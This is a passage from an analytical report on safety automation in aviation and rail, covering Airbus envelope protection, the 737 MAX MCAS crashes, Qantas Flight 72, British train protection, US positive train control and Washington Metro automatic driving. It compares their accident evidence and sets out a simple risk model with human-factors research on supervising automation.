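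This is protective automation, but manufacturers disagree about how firm the limits should be. An Airbus pilot can't exceed them while the protection is working. On Boeing's fly-by-wire 777, the controls get heavier, but the pilot can still exceed the limits with more force. Airbus puts both designs in generation 4.

The protection also depends on sensors. Small vanes on the fuselage measure the angle of attack, and tubes facing the airflow measure airspeed. If the computers detect that these readings are unreliable, an Airbus falls back to simpler rules. It first loses some limits, including the firm one on angle of attack, so the pilot can stall it. After further failures, the sidestick controls the surfaces directly and no limits remain.

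The autopilot often disconnects at the same time, so the crew has to fly by hand, with unfamiliar handling and less protection. This design has led to fatal accidents after such disconnections, as Bainbridge's argument predicts.

### Does it prevent loss of control?

Airbus reports that generation 4 airliners have had 91 percent fewer fatal loss-of-control accidents per flight than generation 3. That figure covers each generation's whole service life, so it gives more weight to recent, safer years for generation 4. The last decade is a better comparison because it covers the same years for both, and in that period generation 3 had 0.06 such accidents per million flights and generation 4 had none.

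Generation 4 aircraft made roughly 150 million flights in that decade, based on Airbus's traffic figures. At generation 3's rate, they would have had about nine fatal loss-of-control accidents, so chance can't explain the difference, but safer airlines and younger aircraft might.

One check is to look at accidents that envelope protection isn't mainly meant to prevent, as Cicchino did with crashes on slow roads. Without loss-of-control accidents, the rate is 0.08 fatal accidents per million flights for generation 3 and 0.04 for generation 4. Something other than protection against loss of control therefore seems to have halved the rate. If it also halved loss-of-control accidents, generation 4 would still be expected to have had four or five of them, and the chance of none would be about 1 percent.

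This result depends on which accidents are included. Without accidents that killed only people on the ground, the total rates fall to 0.13 and 0.02. The same calculation then predicts two or three loss-of-control accidents for generation 4, and the chance of there being none rises to about 8 percent. The check could also be too strict, since envelope protection helps pilots pull up hard to avoid terrain. Envelope protection probably reduces loss-of-control accidents, but by less than the 91 percent figure suggests.

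The ten-year window also makes generation 4 look safer because it excludes fatal loss-of-control accidents that occurred as recently as 2014. Some of them happened after the autopilot had disconnected.

A comparison of two similar aircraft is less favourable. The original A320 family and the 737NG are about the same size and do similar work, but only the A320 has envelope protection. According to Boeing, the A320 family has had 0.07 fatal crashes that destroyed the aircraft per million departures, compared with 0.08 for the 737NG. These rates cover each type's entire history, and the A320 entered service about a decade earlier, when flying was more dangerous.

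The A320 rate is based on 14 crashes and the 737NG rate on 11. By a rough calculation, the A320's true rate could be anywhere from less than half the 737NG's to about twice it. Eliminating loss-of-control accidents would reduce generation 3's fatal accidents by about 43 percent, so this comparison is consistent with envelope protection either preventing all such accidents or making no difference.

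Airbus has an interest in how it groups the aircraft. Every model it now makes is fly-by-wire, and its aircraft made 79 percent of generation 4's flights in 2025. Boeing's best-selling 737 is in generation 3. Boeing's *2003 Statistical Summary* (2004) instead put the A320, the 777 and both the 1980s and 1990s versions of the 737 in a single "current" generation.

Two of Airbus's decisions lower generation 4's accident rate. Airbus counts the 737 MAX as generation 3, which fits its definition because the MAX isn't fully fly-by-wire. It also leaves out the Air India Boeing 787 that crashed in June 2025, killing 260 people, because investigators have not yet determined the cause. (Boeing leaves it out too.) Counting the 787 crash and moving the MAX to generation 4 would raise generation 4's rate from 0.04 to nearly 0.06, still less than half of generation 3's rate.

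How investigators classify accidents can also hide harm caused by automation. Airbus's definition of loss of control excludes accidents due primarily to a system failure. Boeing's regional figures put the 2019 Ethiopian Airlines crash, in which a computer repeatedly pushed the nose down, under system failure. A count of only loss-of-control accidents could therefore reflect the crashes a protective system prevents but omit the ones it causes.

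### The 737 MAX

The 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they are mounted higher and further forward. At a high angle of attack, the engine casings generate lift, which tends to raise the nose. This lift made the control column too light as the aircraft approached a stall. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to correct this. When the flaps were up, the autopilot was off and the angle of attack was high, MCAS lowered the nose by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

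Boeing originally planned for MCAS to move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, and only when both angle of attack and load factor were high. After flight tests, it extended MCAS to lower speeds, raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and dropped the load factor condition. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight.

A pilot could stop MCAS with the electric trim switches on the control column, which also move the stabiliser. But if the sensor still showed a high angle, MCAS started again five seconds after the pilot released the switches. The limit of 2.5 degrees applied to each activation, not to the total. If a pilot reversed only 2 degrees each time, the stabiliser would end up half a degree further nose-down with every cycle. If the pilot made no correction, two activations could move it almost as far nose-down as it could go.

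On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column interrupts automatic nose-down trim, but it didn't stop MCAS. Boeing also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Boeing assumed that if MCAS activated wrongly, crews would recognise a runaway stabiliser and respond within seconds. The NTSB later found that Boeing's simulator tests of this assumption had not included the other alarms that a bad sensor would set off.

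In October 2018, mechanics fitted a Lion Air 737 MAX with a replacement sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. On the next flight, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The crew turned off the electric trim with two cutout switches, turned a wheel by hand to adjust the stabiliser, and completed the flight.

A different crew took off from Jakarta in the same aircraft the next morning. The captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and the two pilots' instruments showed different speeds and altitudes. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times with the trim switches. He then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter, and the aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

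Boeing then told airlines that a bad sensor could cause repeated nose-down trim and reminded crews to use the cutout switches. In March 2019, the reading from one of the sensors on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX jumped to nearly 75 degrees just after takeoff. The crew used the switches, but the engines were still at takeoff power and the aircraft was flying so fast that the pilots couldn't turn the trim wheel by hand. They turned the electric trim back on, MCAS activated again, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

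The two crashes killed 346 people. In both, a protective system acted on false information, and the pilots had to counteract it.

### Qantas Flight 72

Three units on an Airbus A330 independently supply air data to the flight computers. On 7 October 2008, one of these units began sending false readings as Qantas Flight 72 cruised at 37,000 feet on its way to Perth. The autopilot disconnected, and the crew received stall and overspeed warnings at the same time.

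The unit's angle-of-attack data also contained brief spikes, some above 50 degrees. Investigators think it had mislabelled altitude data as angle of attack. The flight computers were designed to filter out such errors. They compared the three readings, and if one suddenly differed from the others, they used an earlier value for 1.2 seconds. But if another spike arrived just as that period ended, the computers could treat it as valid.

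When this happened, the computers behaved as if the aircraft were about to stall and pushed the nose down sharply. The captain pulled back on his sidestick, but the aircraft did not respond at first. The false command lasted less than two seconds. The aircraft lost 650 feet and threw unbelted passengers and crew against the ceiling. A second, milder dive followed less than three minutes later.

The crew landed safely at Learmonth, in Western Australia. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously. Australian investigators found no other case of this fault causing a dive in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the similar A340. Airbus redesigned the software that filtered the readings.

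### Sensors, authority and override

The A330's redundant sensors made false activations much rarer than on the MAX. If each sensor has a probability *p* of giving a dangerously high reading on a flight, a system that relies on one sensor will activate falsely with probability *p*. A system that needs two sensors to agree will activate falsely with probability *p*² if the sensors fail independently. If *p* is one in 100,000, requiring agreement reduces the rate of false activations from one in 100,000 flights to one in 10 billion.

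Sensors don't always fail independently. In 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa A321 froze at similar angles near Bilbao, and the computers rejected the one that was working. The angle-of-attack protection then pushed the nose down until the crew switched off some of the air data units. On Flight 72, the weakness was in the software that chose between sensor readings. Extra sensors make false activations rarer but don't eliminate them, so the aircraft still has to be able to survive them.

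Flight 72 survived because the false command was brief and the aircraft had plenty of altitude. MCAS activated soon after takeoff and kept reactivating. Limiting each activation is not enough if the system can repeat it, so designers also have to keep the total effect small enough for the pilot to counter.

The pilot's override also has to work in the conditions the fault creates. The Qantas captain briefly had no effective override, which is the risk of a firm limit. The Ethiopian crew had cutout switches, but after using them they couldn't turn the manual trim wheel at that speed. They had been told about MCAS, unlike the Lion Air crew who landed safely. Knowing about a system therefore doesn't guarantee survival, but it makes a crew more likely to identify the fault before losing height or gaining too much speed.

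Boeing's redesigned MCAS compares both angle-of-attack sensors and doesn't activate if their readings differ by more than a few degrees. It activates only once for each genuine rise in the angle of attack, and it moves the stabiliser only as far as the pilot can counter with the control column. Pilots now practise handling an MCAS failure in a simulator.

Boeing's crash rate implies that the MAX had made about 7.4 million flights by the end of 2025, fewer than a million of them before regulators grounded it in March 2019. If the risk per flight had stayed the same, the chance of both crashes falling within the first million flights would have been less than 2 percent. This is good evidence that the MAX became safer, though pilots' greater awareness of the danger probably contributed along with the new software.

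## Train protection and positive train control

A train protection system that brakes for no reason usually causes only a delay, because a train can stop while its crew works out what is wrong. A false command from MCAS was so dangerous partly because an airliner can't stop in the same way. The track steers the train, so the system only has to limit how far and how fast it goes. The signalling already determines how far each train may go, so the system doesn't have to recognise hazards the way AEB does.

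These advantages make protective automation practical on a large scale. Britain's Railway Safety Regulations 1999 prohibit trains from running without it, as ORR's *Train protection systems* explains. (ORR, the Office of Rail and Road, is the British rail regulator.)

### Braking curves

A full train protection system has two limits to enforce: the point that the train must not pass and the highest speed allowed on each stretch of track. A train that brakes at a steady rate *a* from speed *v* stops in a distance of

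$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

British designers assume emergency braking at 12 percent of gravity, or about 1.18 metres per second every second. At 75 mph (33.5 metres per second), a train needs

$$d = \frac{33.5^2}{2 \times 1.18} \approx 480 \text{ metres}.$$

At 100 mph it needs about 850 metres, because the distance grows with the square of the speed.

The same formula gives the highest speed from which the train can still stop when it has a distance *s* left:

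$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{2as}.$$

The braking curve shows the highest speed at which the train can pass each point on the track and still slow down or stop in time. The system continuously compares the train's speed with the curve, warns the driver as the train gets close to it, and brakes if the train crosses it. To give the driver five seconds to respond at 75 mph, the warning has to come about 170 metres before the point where the system would brake.

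### Britain's Train Protection and Warning System

The Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) is a cheaper design that checks trains only at certain points. The Train Protection Strategy Group (2015), an industry body, describes its history in *The Strategy for the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS)*. In 1994, British Rail decided not to fit full protection across its network, and the company that took over the track began looking for an alternative. The work became urgent after collisions at Southall in 1997 and Ladbroke Grove in 1999, in both of which a passenger train had passed a red signal.

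By the end of 2003, the railway had fitted TPWS at about 13,000 signals, some 42 percent of the total, for roughly £560 million including the equipment on trains. It mainly chose signals that protect junctions, because other signals accounted for only about 5 percent of the risk from trains passing red signals.

Transmitters between the rails switch on when the signal is red. A pair at the signal, called a train stop, triggers the emergency brake on any train that passes. Another pair further back forms an overspeed sensor. Equipment on the train measures the time between the two transmitters and brakes if the train is going too fast.

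Signals usually have about 180 metres of clear track beyond them before the point where trains could collide. From that figure and the stopping formula, one can estimate the highest speed at which each part of TPWS works:

| What triggers the brakes | Distance to stop in | Calculated limit | Published limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train stop at the signal | 180 metres | 46 mph | 40 mph |
| Overspeed sensor 300 metres before the signal | 480 metres | 75 mph | 75 mph |
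| Extra sensor 750 metres before the signal | 930 metres | 105 mph | 100–105 mph |

The calculation ignores the time brakes take to build up, which may explain the difference in the first row. The railway added the extra sensor, known as TPWS+, at only about 100 high-risk sites. At a signal without one, a train that crosses the overspeed sensor at 100 mph would still be doing about 66 mph at the collision point.

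TPWS has other gaps. A driver who crosses the overspeed sensor slowly can speed up again before the signal. Trains with weaker brakes get less protection, and slippery rails lengthen any train's stopping distance. *Train Protection Strategy* (2024), by the British rail industry's safety body, RSSB, cites collisions at Salisbury Tunnel Junction in 2021 and Talerddig in 2024 as evidence of this last problem. The industry plans to replace TPWS with the European Train Control System, which supervises speed continuously, but expects the change to take at least 30 years.

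### Less risk from each mistake

A signal passed at danger (SPAD) occurs when a train passes a red signal without permission. SPADs fell by 59 percent, from 674 in the 12 months before the Ladbroke Grove collision to 277 in the 12 months to June 2009. The Train Protection Strategy Group gives a fall of 75 percent per train mile, but its rates imply that traffic grew by two-thirds in ten years and then shrank by 2014, so the raw count is more reliable.

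TPWS can't explain most of that fall. An overspeed sensor may stop a train before the signal, but a train stop works only after a SPAD. TPWS should mainly make each SPAD less dangerous.

The industry estimates the risk from each signal passed at danger (SPAD) using how far the train ran past the signal, how likely it was to reach the collision point and how bad a crash would have been. By June 2009, the total estimated risk was 11.8 percent of its March 2001 level. Dividing this by the change in the number of SPADs suggests the average SPAD had become about 70 percent less dangerous. If the number of SPADs had already begun to fall by March 2001, the improvement per SPAD was larger.

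The railway's campaign against SPADs and its withdrawal of old Mark 1 carriages also contributed to this, since safer carriages make any collision less deadly. RSSB estimates that TPWS alone reduced the risk from SPADs, speeding and collisions with the buffers at the end of a line by 60 percent. This is a modelled risk rather than a count of deaths, because fatal SPADs, which averaged one a year between 1992 and 1999, are too rare to show a clear trend.

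The equipment itself seems very reliable. Between 2002 and April 2013 there were 1,770 SPADs in which TPWS should have applied the brakes, and it didn't work in five. An undetected equipment fault caused only one of the five failures. In the others, staff had switched off faulty equipment or removed a fuse, or the signal had lost power.

### Do protected drivers become careless?

Signals passed at danger (SPADs) did not become more common after 2003, which suggests that drivers were not relying on the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) to stop them. RSSB counted 288 SPADs in 2023/24, close to the figure for 2009. The safety campaign could have offset some increase caused by complacency, but there is no sign of enough complacency to cancel out the benefit of TPWS.

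TPWS also gives drivers little reason to rely on it. A driver it stops has to report the incident to the signaller and face an investigation, so a driver who routinely relied on it to stop the train would soon lose their career. Car owners don't have to report it when AEB stops their car, and can simply drive on.

Britain's older Automatic Warning System (AWS), which dates from the 1950s, has a different weakness. A bell rings in the cab as the train approaches a green signal, and a horn sounds for a yellow or red one. If the driver doesn't press a button within two to three seconds of the horn, the train brakes. A driver who has pressed the button at thousands of yellow signals can do it without thinking. Before the 1996 collision at Watford Junction, a driver apparently acknowledged two warnings and still didn't brake in time for the red signal.

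AWS can therefore prompt a driver who is about to miss a signal, but its only evidence that the driver is paying attention is a button press, which a driver can make by reflex. The hand-on-wheel reminders in Teslas have the same flaw. TPWS avoids it because it can still brake the train at a red signal after the driver has pressed the button at the preceding yellow one.

Some drivers may have become slower to respond to AWS once TPWS was also installed. Global Railway Review's *Better safety, not more safety* gives one practitioner's account of a depot where, after 2003, AWS stopped more and more trains because drivers hadn't pressed the button in time. This is weak evidence because it comes from a single depot and the cab equipment had also changed.

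A more serious problem is that drivers can reset TPWS after it stops the train and carry on towards whatever the signal was protecting. By the end of 2014, TPWS had stopped 929 trains that had passed a red signal without the driver taking action, and this had happened in 41 of those cases.

Many of these drivers probably misunderstood what had happened. On the original panel, the same light flashed whether the train had passed a red signal, approached one too fast or braked because the driver was late to acknowledge AWS. No alarm sounded for a SPAD, and if the driver pressed the reset button, the brakes released after a minute. Frequent unnecessary braking at speed restrictions also got drivers into the habit of assuming nothing was wrong.

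Resetting and continuing has become less common. Thirty of the 41 cases happened before 2009. Drivers seem to have reset and continued about 6 percent of the time before 2009 and 2.5 percent afterwards, based on the average rate at which TPWS stopped trains. Panels in new trains show in words that the train has passed a red signal. One operator also began checking its trains' data recorders, found many brake applications that drivers had never reported, and cut the number of unreported ones almost to zero.

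### Positive train control in the United States

American investigators had wanted train protection for decades. NTSB's *Testimony on Amtrak* (2019) identifies the first accident that train protection would have prevented as a 1969 collision between two commuter trains in Darien, Connecticut, which killed four people. The American version, positive train control (PTC), is designed to prevent collisions between trains, derailments caused by speeding, trains entering work zones, and trains running through a switch set the wrong way.

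Congress acted after a Metrolink commuter train and a freight train collided head-on at Chatsworth, California, in September 2008, killing 25 people and injuring 102. The commuter train's driver had been sending text messages. Sumwalt (2018), then the NTSB's chairman, told Congress that PTC could have prevented the collision.

The Rail Safety Improvement Act, passed that year, required railways to install PTC by 2015. Congress extended the deadline twice, and the railways finished shortly before the final deadline at the end of 2020, according to FOX 5 New York's *Railroads install PTC safety technology before deadline*.

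NTSB member Jennifer Homendy said in a webcast, reported by Trains, that the agency had by then investigated 154 accidents it thought PTC would have prevented. They killed 305 people and injured 6,883. That is about three accidents and six deaths a year. Investigators judged what a working system should have done in each accident, so the count doesn't show how well PTC works in service. The death toll also depends on a few disasters, and Chatsworth alone accounts for 8 percent of it.

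A good test of PTC would be to keep counting these accidents in the same way. At the old rate, about 15 would have happened between 2021 and 2025, but only three if PTC prevented four-fifths of them. The chance of three or fewer would be about 1 in 5,000 if PTC had no benefit. The actual result would be less clear-cut, because these accidents may already have been getting rarer and some lines had PTC well before 2020.

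A count of all railway accidents would be a much worse test, since many are outside PTC's scope. In 2022, an Amtrak train hit a lorry at a level crossing near Mendon, Missouri. In 2023, a freight train derailed at East Palestine, Ohio, after a wheel bearing overheated. PTC does not detect lorries on crossings or failing bearings, so neither accident is evidence that it doesn't work.

### Automatic driving on the Washington Metro

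The Washington Metro allows a rough comparison between manual driving and supervised automatic driving. In both modes, automatic train protection (ATP) keeps trains apart and enforces speed limits. In the supervised mode, automatic train operation (ATO) also drives the train and stops it at each platform while the operator watches.

Washington Metro trains have been able to drive themselves since the system opened in 1976. In June 2009, a train running under automatic train operation (ATO) hit a stopped train near Fort Totten station, killing nine people and injuring 80 (The GW Hatchet, *Metro expands weekend hours automatic train operation*, 2025). The equipment that locates trains had failed to detect the stopped one. The moving train was still receiving commands to run at 55 mph when it hit the other train, according to a finding quoted in Railway Age's *WMATA Restores ATO to All Lines*.

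ATO and ATP both relied on this false information, so they failed together, leaving the operator as the only backup. The crash also shows that stopping a train is safe only if the system can detect the stopped train's location.

The Metro went back to manual driving for 15 years. This meant a person would already be driving if the detection equipment failed again, though it didn't improve the equipment itself. The Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority (WMATA), which runs the Metro, restored automatic train operation on the Red Line in December 2024 and on the last three lines on 15 June 2025, according to Mass Transit's *WMATA begins automatic train operation on entire rail system* (2025).

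The trains soon began running past their stopping points at stations. WMATA's *Automatic Train Operations Update* (2025) reports that 99.97 percent of 674,249 automatic stops were correct, which leaves about 200 overruns in under four months. The overrun rate was roughly 12 times the manual rate, based on WMATA's figures for station stops. After changes to procedures and equipment, it fell to about four times the manual rate by early April. The Washington Metrorail Safety Commission (WMSC), which oversees the Metro, refused that month to let WMATA extend ATO to other lines, then approved the next step in May.

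These overruns are mostly a nuisance. The train is still on track that ATP has cleared, and passengers have to travel on to the next station. Overrunning a red signal is more dangerous, and WMATA claims that ATO reduces this risk. The figures below come from WMSC's *7000 Series Railcar Software Update Initial Observation Run* (2025) and WMSC's *Red Signal Overrun at Brentwood Rail Yard* (2026):

| Year | Main way of driving | Station overruns, 1 January to 29 October | Red signal overruns |
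|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Manual | 111 | 14 |
| 2025 | Increasingly ATO | 538 | 11 |
| 2026 | ATO | – | 9 by the end of May |

WMATA's evidence for its claim was that by April 2025, trains had overrun no red signals in automatic train operation (ATO) and three on the lines that were still driven manually. But the Red Line's automatic stops were only about a sixth of the system's total, so if the three overruns had been spread randomly across all stops, there was about a 60 percent chance that none would be in ATO.

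ATO also handles the easier driving, as Tesla's Autopilot does. WMSC's *Automatic Train Operation Violations* (2024) describes a draft plan that keeps manual driving for rail yards, bad weather, and times when trains share a single track or crews are working on the line. Some red signal overruns happen in these conditions, and WMATA counts them against manual driving in its comparison.

The yearly totals avoid this problem because they include every train. They show neither the reduction that WMATA's claim would predict nor clear harm. In April 2026, WMSC's *Automatic Train Protection (ATP) Cut Out Inspection* (2026) called that year's increase statistically significant, based on six overruns in 98 days compared with 12 in all of 2025 (WMSC's later report gives 11). But if the underlying rate hadn't changed, the chance of an increase at least that large would still be about one in six. With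 nine overruns by the end of May, the chance is about one in ten.

Bainbridge's argument implies that operators who mostly watch should do worse when they have to drive. Europe's Rail's *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (2026) predicts more boredom, fatigue and skill loss among drivers who supervise automatic trains, but it bases this on an analysis of their tasks, not on measurements of drivers.

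The overrun at Brentwood in September 2025 looks like an example. The train had stopped receiving speed commands, so the operator was driving by hand. They watched for a signal on the right, forgot that this one was on the left, and stopped 603 feet past it. But operators also made mistakes at left-hand signals when nearly all driving was manual. Two of the 14 overruns in 2024 involved left-hand signals, the same number as in 2025.

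The evidence of trouble is better when automatic train protection (ATP) is off. If a train loses its speed commands, a controller can let the operator cut out ATP, after which the train won't brake automatically for a hazard. The rules then require passengers to get off and normally limit the train to 15 mph. On the night of 18 February 2026, the operators of four trains cut out ATP at Capitol South station, and controllers applied both rules to only one of the trains. Two days later, near West Falls Church, an operator with ATP cut out went faster than 15 mph and passed a red signal.

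## When the automation backs up the human, and when the human backs up the automation

The Metro operators who cut out automatic train protection were still driving their trains, but nothing would brake for them if they made a mistake. An operator who watches a train drive itself has the opposite job, because he is there to catch the machine's mistakes. The ten cases divide in the same way:

| Case | Acts first | Backup | How often the backup has to act | What keeps it ready | Outcome | Evidence on safety |
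|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia Tech recordings | Car | Driver | Unknown; a crash or near-crash about every 5,400 miles | Imprecise steering that needs help | Distraction, near-crashes | Weak: 13 events with both systems on |
| MIT's Autopilot recordings | Car | Driver | About every 13 miles | Frequent, mild failures | Timely takeovers | Weak: unnoticed hazards may leave no trace |
| Reminders and gaze cameras | Car | Driver | Once in half an hour on the test track | Alerts and lockouts | Glances, staged collisions | Fair for attention, weak for crashes |
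| AEB and lane keeping | Driver | Car | Rarely | Sensors that are nearly always on | Police-reported crashes | Strong for AEB, modest for lane keeping |
| Nissan and BMW systems | Car | Driver, then AEB | Unknown | Hands on the wheel | Claims and crashes | Weak: no clear effect |
| Super Cruise | Car | Driver, then AEB | A takeover request every nine minutes | Face camera and lockouts | Hard braking, crashes | Weak: eight usable crashes |
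| Tesla's crash rates | Car | Driver, then AEB | Unknown | Attention reminders | Airbag crashes per mile | Weak: many miles, poor comparisons |
| Cockpit collision systems | Pilot | Warning system or autopilot | A "pull up" warning every 5,000 to 7,000 flights in the mid-1990s | Equipment that is always on, simulator practice | Terrain crashes, simulated collisions | Strong for GPWS, mostly modelled for TCAS |
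| Airliner flight controls | Pilot | Computers | Rarely | Several sensors that check each other | Fatal accidents | Fair for envelope protection; MCAS led to two crashes |
| British train protection | Driver | Automatic brakes | About 160 times a year at red signals | Equipment that is always on | Modelled risk | Fair |

The clearest benefits all come from systems in which the machine backs up the human. This is partly because those systems are nearly always on, which makes them easier to study. The evidence on systems that a human supervises is too weak to rule out either a benefit or a harm.

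The supervised cases also all involve cars. Trains and aircraft have supervised automation too, but the Washington Metro's red signal overruns showed no clear effect of automatic driving, and the airliner accident rates don't isolate the autopilot's effect.

### Risk per hazard

A simple model shows why it matters who acts first. Call a situation a hazard if it will end in a crash unless the driver or the car responds. If a person driving manually misses a share *m* of hazards, the risk per hazard is

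$$R_{\text{manual}} = m.$$

Under supervised automation, the system fails to deal with a share *a* of the same hazards. It also creates *n* new hazards for each original one, perhaps by following the wrong painted line towards an exit. The supervisor misses a share *m′* of all these failures, so the risk is

$$R_{\text{supervised}} = (a+n)\,m'.$$

Under protective automation, a crash requires the driver to miss the hazard and the protection to fail as well, which it does with probability *b*. False interventions add a harm *f*:

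$$R_{\text{protective}} = mb + f.$$

Take an invented example in which a manual driver misses one hazard in 1,000 (*m* = 0.001) and the automation mishandles or creates 30 per 1,000 (*a* + *n* = 0.03). On its own, the automation is 30 times as bad as the driver. But supervision is still safer than manual driving as long as

$$m' < \frac{m}{a+n} = \frac{0.001}{0.03} \approx 0.033.$$

| Share of failures the supervisor misses | Crashes per million hazards |
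|---|---|
| 0.1% | 30 |
| 1% | 300 |
| 3.3% | 1,000 (the same as manual driving) |
| 10% | 3,000 |
| 30% | 9,000 |

Partial automation can improve safety even when it reduces attention. A supervisor who misses 1 percent of failures is ten times as likely as a manual driver to miss something, but crashes 70 percent less often.

Even a driver who never looked away could have a higher *m′* than *m*, though, so how often drivers look away is not a good way to estimate *m′*. *m′* applies only to the hazards that the automation gets wrong, which may be unusually hard for people too, such as a stopped car at night that appears when the vehicle ahead swerves. The supervisor also has to realise that the car isn't going to respond.

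### What protection does to the driver

In the same example, suppose that protection fails half the time (*b* = 0.5), roughly the rate the crash data suggest for AEB and rear-end crashes, and that false interventions add 10 crashes per million hazards. The total is then 510 crashes per million hazards, compared with 300 for a supervisor who misses 1 percent of failures, so protective automation isn't always safer.

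Less can go wrong when the automation backs up the human. If a supervising driver falls asleep, the risk rises to 30,000 crashes per million hazards, whereas if the protection never works, the risk is only 1,010, provided that the driver is as careful as before and false interventions stay rare.

The driver might not be as careful, because *m* can itself change under protection. If it rises to *m*ₚ, protection still reduces crashes as long as

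$$m_p < \frac{m-f}{b}.$$

With these numbers, the benefit would disappear only if the driver became almost twice as likely to miss a hazard. If protection failed 95 percent of the time, which is close to the measured effect of lane keeping on road departures, a 4 percent rise in that likelihood would erase the benefit. Driver complacency can therefore cancel the benefit of weak protection much more easily than that of strong protection.

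Protection can also make people more careful. Forward collision warning may alert a driver before AEB has to brake, and British train drivers face an investigation if TPWS stops their train. Crash studies don't need to separate these effects, because they compare total risk with and without the system.

The value of *b* depends on more than whether the equipment works. TPWS almost always applies the brakes when it should, but a fast train may still not stop before the collision point. The problem with MCAS on the 737 MAX, by contrast, was *f*.

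### Could the middle be the worst?

The model allows for the dangerous middle that Wiener and Curry suspected. As automation becomes more reliable, *a* + *n* falls, but the supervisor may pay less attention, so *m′* rises. What happens to the risk depends on which changes faster. With invented numbers again:

| Failures per 1,000 hazards | Supervisor misses | Crashes per million hazards |
|---|---|---|
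| 300 | 0.2% | 600 |
| 30 | 10% | 3,000 |
| 1 | 50% | 500 |

The risk is highest in the middle row because the supervisor's attention falls faster than the failure rate. If she missed only 1 percent of failures at that level, the risk would be 300 and there would be no peak. A middle level of automation can therefore be the most dangerous, but it need not be.

As in Wiener and Curry's guess, the middle in this table is a level of reliability, not a share of the driving.

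### More automation, worse performance when it fails

The best quantitative evidence for a general danger is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which found that more automation improves performance while the automation works but worsens it when the automation fails. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and two colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Three of the four had worked on the meta-analysis.

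The researchers divided tasks into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. They counted a system as more automated if it took over a later stage or did more of the work within a stage. Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the researchers used statistically significant differences to rank the conditions in each experiment. They then calculated how closely the ranking by automation matched the ranking by performance, on a scale from −1 (the opposite order) to +1 (the same order).

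Routine performance tended to improve with more automation, with an average of +0.51 across 16 experiments. Performance after the automation broke down and people had to take over tended to decline, with an average of −0.34 across nine experiments, though four of those found no loss. People's awareness of the situation also tended to decline with more automation, with an average of −0.29.

The losses seemed to grow most when automation went beyond analysing information and began to choose the action. In six experiments that compared systems on either side of this boundary, the correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90, but the published results imply that only two of the six measured such performance. Choosing actions themselves plausibly keeps people ready to act, but two experiments can't establish where the boundary is.

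In the model's terms, the meta-analysis shows that *m′* tends to rise with more automation, as Bainbridge would expect. It doesn't measure how often real automation fails, so it can't show whether total risk rises.

The meta-analysis is also poor evidence that partial automation is the most dangerous kind. If losses grow steadily with the degree of automation, people should cope better when a partial system fails than when a full one does. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) reports a result consistent with this. People responded faster on a monitoring task when the computer found and identified targets but the pilot controlled weapon release than they did under full automation. The meta-analysis doesn't show that intermediate automation is ideal either, because each increase in automation seemed to bring some loss.

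The scale also fits the supervised cases in the table better than the protective ones, because it measures how much of the work a machine does, not whether the human or the machine acts first. On Volvo's test track, the car chose and carried out every action, and some drivers then hit an obstacle it didn't respond to. AEB also chooses and carries out an action, so it would rank high on the same scale. But if AEB fails, the driver is already driving and doesn't have to take over.

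### A test with nuclear operators

Most participants in the 18 experiments were students, and few had professional experience of the task. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the lumberjack effect on licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. The crews carried out realistic procedures with different amounts of automation. With more automation, they were no worse at handling failures and were more aware of the situation.

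Wickens and colleagues raised five objections. The most important is that the automation never failed. The automation was a computer system that helped crews work through procedures, and the failure was in a valve in the plant. A crew with more help from a working computer might well handle a broken valve better, but this is little evidence of what happens when the computer is wrong. In the model's terms, the experiment measures how people respond to hazards with the automation's help, whereas *m′* is about hazards the automation has mishandled.

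They also objected that the awareness test had crews say which readings mattered, not what the readings currently were. The crews reported feeling more out of the loop with more automation. With only eight crews for each order of conditions, the experiment could have missed a real loss of performance. It also didn't measure routine performance, so it couldn't test the trade-off between routine work and failures.

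In *The Harder They Fall*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) answered each objection and stood by their conclusion. In a reply to another critic, they doubted that experimental data can predict performance in any reasonably complex system. The two sides also disagreed about what counts as an automation failure, and Skraaning and Jamieson later examined several airline accidents to show how complicated such a failure can be.

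The nuclear experiment points to a gap in the evidence for the lumberjack effect, but doesn't refute it. Wickens and colleagues concede that their meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex settings, and consider it an open question whether the effect applies there.

### Is poor feedback to blame?

The psychologist Donald Norman thought that people were blaming automation for a problem of design. *The "Problem" of Automation* (Norman, 1989) describes a China Airlines Boeing 747 on which one engine slowly lost power in 1985. The autopilot compensated until it could do no more, and the aircraft then rolled and dived 31,500 feet before the crew recovered it. Norman imagined a first officer flying by hand instead. The first officer would probably have said that he was having to correct more and more, and the captain would have found the fault much earlier. The captain would have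 been equally far from the controls in both cases, so Norman concluded that the problem was the autopilot's failure to report its growing corrections.

He also described a case without automation, the 1979 crash of a commuter aircraft on Cape Cod after the captain became incapacitated during the approach. The first officer made the required calls and got no answer, but this captain rarely answered. In a United Airlines simulator study in which captains pretended to be incapacitated, a quarter of the aircraft hit the ground.

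Norman took this as evidence that feedback matters more than automation. It also shows that supervising is difficult even when a human is flying. In both accidents, the person serving as the backup realised too late that he had to act.

Better feedback can be hard to provide. In another of Norman's examples, an autopilot compensated for a fuel leak by turning the control wheel. Any of the three crew members could have seen the wheel turn, but they noticed it only after the second officer spotted an odd fuel reading. When researchers informally repeated the incident in a simulator, another second officer missed the turned wheel even though he had read the accident report. Norman admitted that nobody yet knew how to keep operators informed without irritating them.

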